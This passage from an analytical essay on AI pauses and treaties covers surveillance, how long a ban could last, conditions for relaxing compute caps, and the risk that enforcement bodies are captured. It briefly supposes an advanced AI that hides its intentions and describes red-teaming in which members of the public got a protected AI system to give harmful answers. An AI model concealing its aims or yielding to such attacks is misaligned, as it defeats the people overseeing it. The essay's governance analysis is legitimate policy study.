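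Bostrom argues that to guard against such a technology, states would need to watch everyone closely enough to intercept an attack while it was being prepared. He describes a tag worn around the neck that sends video and sound to computers, which alert officials to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments themselves would pose other dangers, for instance if a new weapon greatly favoured whoever struck first. Preventing those dangers would take an authority able to restrain even the great powers.

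He also doubts that governments could wait to act until the danger was obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread in days.

The argument depends on conditions that none of the historical cases meets. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, and even Aum Shinrikyo, with money and trained scientists, failed to make working biological weapons. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention hopeless and favours slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up the defences against them. On his account, a vulnerability ends when a defence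 becomes affordable, so a limit has to last until then, or permanently if no defence is possible.

### Buying time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI development, but they do not expect it to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that somebody would evade the ban. They would use the time before then to make human researchers far more intelligent through biotechnology, hoping that these people could build superintelligence safely.

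The plan to end the ban by raising human intelligence could take decades. If it relied on editing embryos, governments would have to relax their limits on embryo editing, and the children would need perhaps 25 years to become researchers. A ban with a 5 per cent yearly risk of failure would have only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting that long. Methods that worked on adults could be quicker, but nobody has yet shown one that raises intelligence by as much as the plan requires.

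Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably restrain AI for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for several decades, because governments change, many actors might try to evade the limits, and secret research on algorithms is hard to find. He would use the time mainly for research on making AI safe, much of it done by AI systems.

He also weighs delay against the dangers people already face. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove these dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk these dangers pose during that year.

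Suppose that risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but the yearly reduction falls below 0.75 points after about nine years and below 0.1 points after about 28. Someone concerned only with people now alive would therefore end the pause much sooner than someone who gives great weight to future generations. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, but he still objects to demanding near-certainty before work resumes, because the last reductions in risk may take longer than they are worth.

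Models published in late 2026 suggest that a pause could soon become unsustainable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers how long rivals could keep checking one another as computing power grows. For a proposed 36-month pause, the last review at which the agreement could still be sustained came at about month 19. Doubling the time that AI would take to advance at full speed hardly changed this timing.

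*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a leader that must keep its risk below a ceiling and finish its pause before losing its lead. In one scenario, the leader needs 35.5 months of safety research to bring its risk down to the ceiling, but its lead lasts only 12. These figures depend on assumptions about rivals and research that nobody can yet check. They still illustrate a problem, because a pause must last as long as the safety research takes, but rivals and cheaper computing limit how long it can last.

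### When a pause might never end

Some critics of an AI pause worry that it would last too long. Companies may never be able to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it could hide its intentions. Chips and methods would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it might release several years' progress at once. Officials would then have good reason to extend the pause at each review. As training became cheaper, officials would have to monitor more and more people, and the critics fear that only a global police power could do that.

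Some past pauses have been lifted, and others have become permanent. Biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, then resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference the following year. Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. That summer it decided to close all its reactors, and the last ones stopped in 2023. The biologists had agreed on precautions that let them continue, whereas many German voters and politicians had wanted to abandon nuclear power long before the accident. A pause is likely to become permanent if its supporters do not agree on what would make the technology acceptable.

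*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems that might have experiences of their own. They were similarly uncertain whether a moratorium would stay temporary or block valuable developments indefinitely.

Others would rule out some kinds of AI permanently. Carlsmith discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and to build more limited tools instead, which Aguirre hopes could provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith doubts that they would provide enough. He thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that a permanent ban could not be enforced.

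A permanent ban is more plausible for mirror bacteria, because mirror molecules alone could provide most of their benefits. The case for a permanent ban is therefore weakest for technologies with large benefits that nothing else can provide, even if they are also very dangerous.

### Conditions for relaxing an AI limit

Few treaties set out how they would end if they succeeded. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He considers a compute cap that the NATO countries and China have accepted but some weaker AI powers have not. If the conditions for relaxing the cap were stated in advance, the parties could raise it in steps and perhaps eventually remove it.

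Finke judges each type of condition by four standards. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it or opponents of AI try to block it. It is verifiable if all parties can tell whether it has been met. The other two standards are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to states and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. He gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

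| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
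| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only condition he rates high on accuracy. But it is hard to write a test for it. In an experiment Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as a pass, its limits would have been relaxed too early.

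An expert council could judge the evidence instead, but governments might disagree with its estimates or care more about unemployment than rogue AI. A period without accidents would be easier to measure, but it would provide little evidence about the more powerful systems the treaty had prevented. This condition would also give anyone who wanted to preserve the ban a reason to cause an accident. A global project could replace the race with joint development, but it would need extraordinary cooperation and might become powerful relative to its members. If ending the ban required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing.

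Finke proposes starting the cap before agreeing on how to relax it. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions dealing with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

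Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, with twelve months' notice for withdrawal. They cite a public statement from late 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Such an open-ended limit would suit people who think the danger is extreme. Under Finke's plan, a less certain government would need to commit for only a few years.

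### Would five years work?

An agreement with a 5 per cent risk of failure each year has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Even five years is much longer than the 19 months that *Agreements Have a Clock* found supportable in its example.

The deadline has two problems that Finke himself raises against fixed time limits. Companies that expected the agreement to end could prepare larger projects beforehand, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would know when to lobby. His proposal reduces the second problem by giving governments conditions to debate, but it does not remove either. A company that wanted the cap to end could lobby one important government to reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, without having to persuade anyone that AI had become safe.

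Finke cites the relative success of the five-power naval treaty as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty if no one outside it could build frontier AI. But Japan ended the naval treaty for all five powers on the earliest date its terms allowed.

The incentive to block an agreement would be weaker if the cap continued for the two extra years unless a large majority voted to end it, much as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests renews unless a party objects. Governments worried about a permanent ban could instead insist on a cap that rises by a small, published amount each year if talks fail. Blocking an agreement would then bring less reward, because companies would gain only slightly more room to train.

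The organisation might also fail to produce usable conditions. Finke's model is the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed to do research in 1985 and adopted limits two years later. But negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol for biological weapons and failed. AI is probably closer to the biological weapons case, because the evidence that a model is safe may include the methods used to build it. Carlsmith points out that American companies would fear that an international body with Chinese staff would leak those methods, and Chinese companies would have the same fear about American staff. Without a way to protect secrets, the organisation could know what counts as safe but be unable to check whether anyone had achieved it.

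Finke chose four months' notice because no one had completed a frontier data centre faster than that. He imagines an outsider starting to build one and the parties needing time to stay ahead of it. Four months' notice offers less protection against a party that leaves, since that party may already have large data centres running permitted AI and could start training on them as soon as its notice expired. Twelve months would give the other parties more time to respond, but would also hold them to the cap for longer while an outsider caught up. They could accept the longer period more safely if monitoring let them see new data centres early.

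### Power that outlasts the danger

An institution strong enough to prevent every breach could also be hard to remove. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might forbid the experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. He adds that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say unusual things. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

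The hazard-rate arithmetic can compare the risk of a fatal breach with the risk that somebody permanently captures the institution meant to prevent it. Suppose that without a strong institution there is a 1 per cent chance of a fatal breach each year. A powerful inspectorate cuts this to 0.1 per cent, but adds a 0.5 per cent yearly chance that somebody captures it and can never be removed. If both outcomes are equally bad, the inspectorate raises the chance of avoiding them for fifty years from 61 to 74 per cent. If the yearly chance of capture is 1 per cent instead, the inspectorate lowers the chance of avoiding both from 61 to 58 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that better enforcement can make the world less safe if it also makes power much harder to take back.

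Existing arms control bodies are nowhere near this powerful. The IAEA cannot enter Iran's bombed nuclear sites, and the OPCW could not find Syria's hidden weapons while Assad ruled. The danger is what a long AI ban might require once many people could afford to break it. While frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. That is a good reason to make early use of that time and not to count on a cap lasting until training is cheap.

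Governments could design oversight to be less dangerous if captured. Carlsmith suggests dividing it among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and including sunset clauses, which end powers on a fixed date unless renewed. The inspectors' most intrusive powers could have a separate end date from the limit they enforce. Governments would then have to justify renewing those powers even if everyone still supported the ban. But an opponent of the ban could try to make it unenforceable by blocking the renewal, without having to repeal the ban itself.
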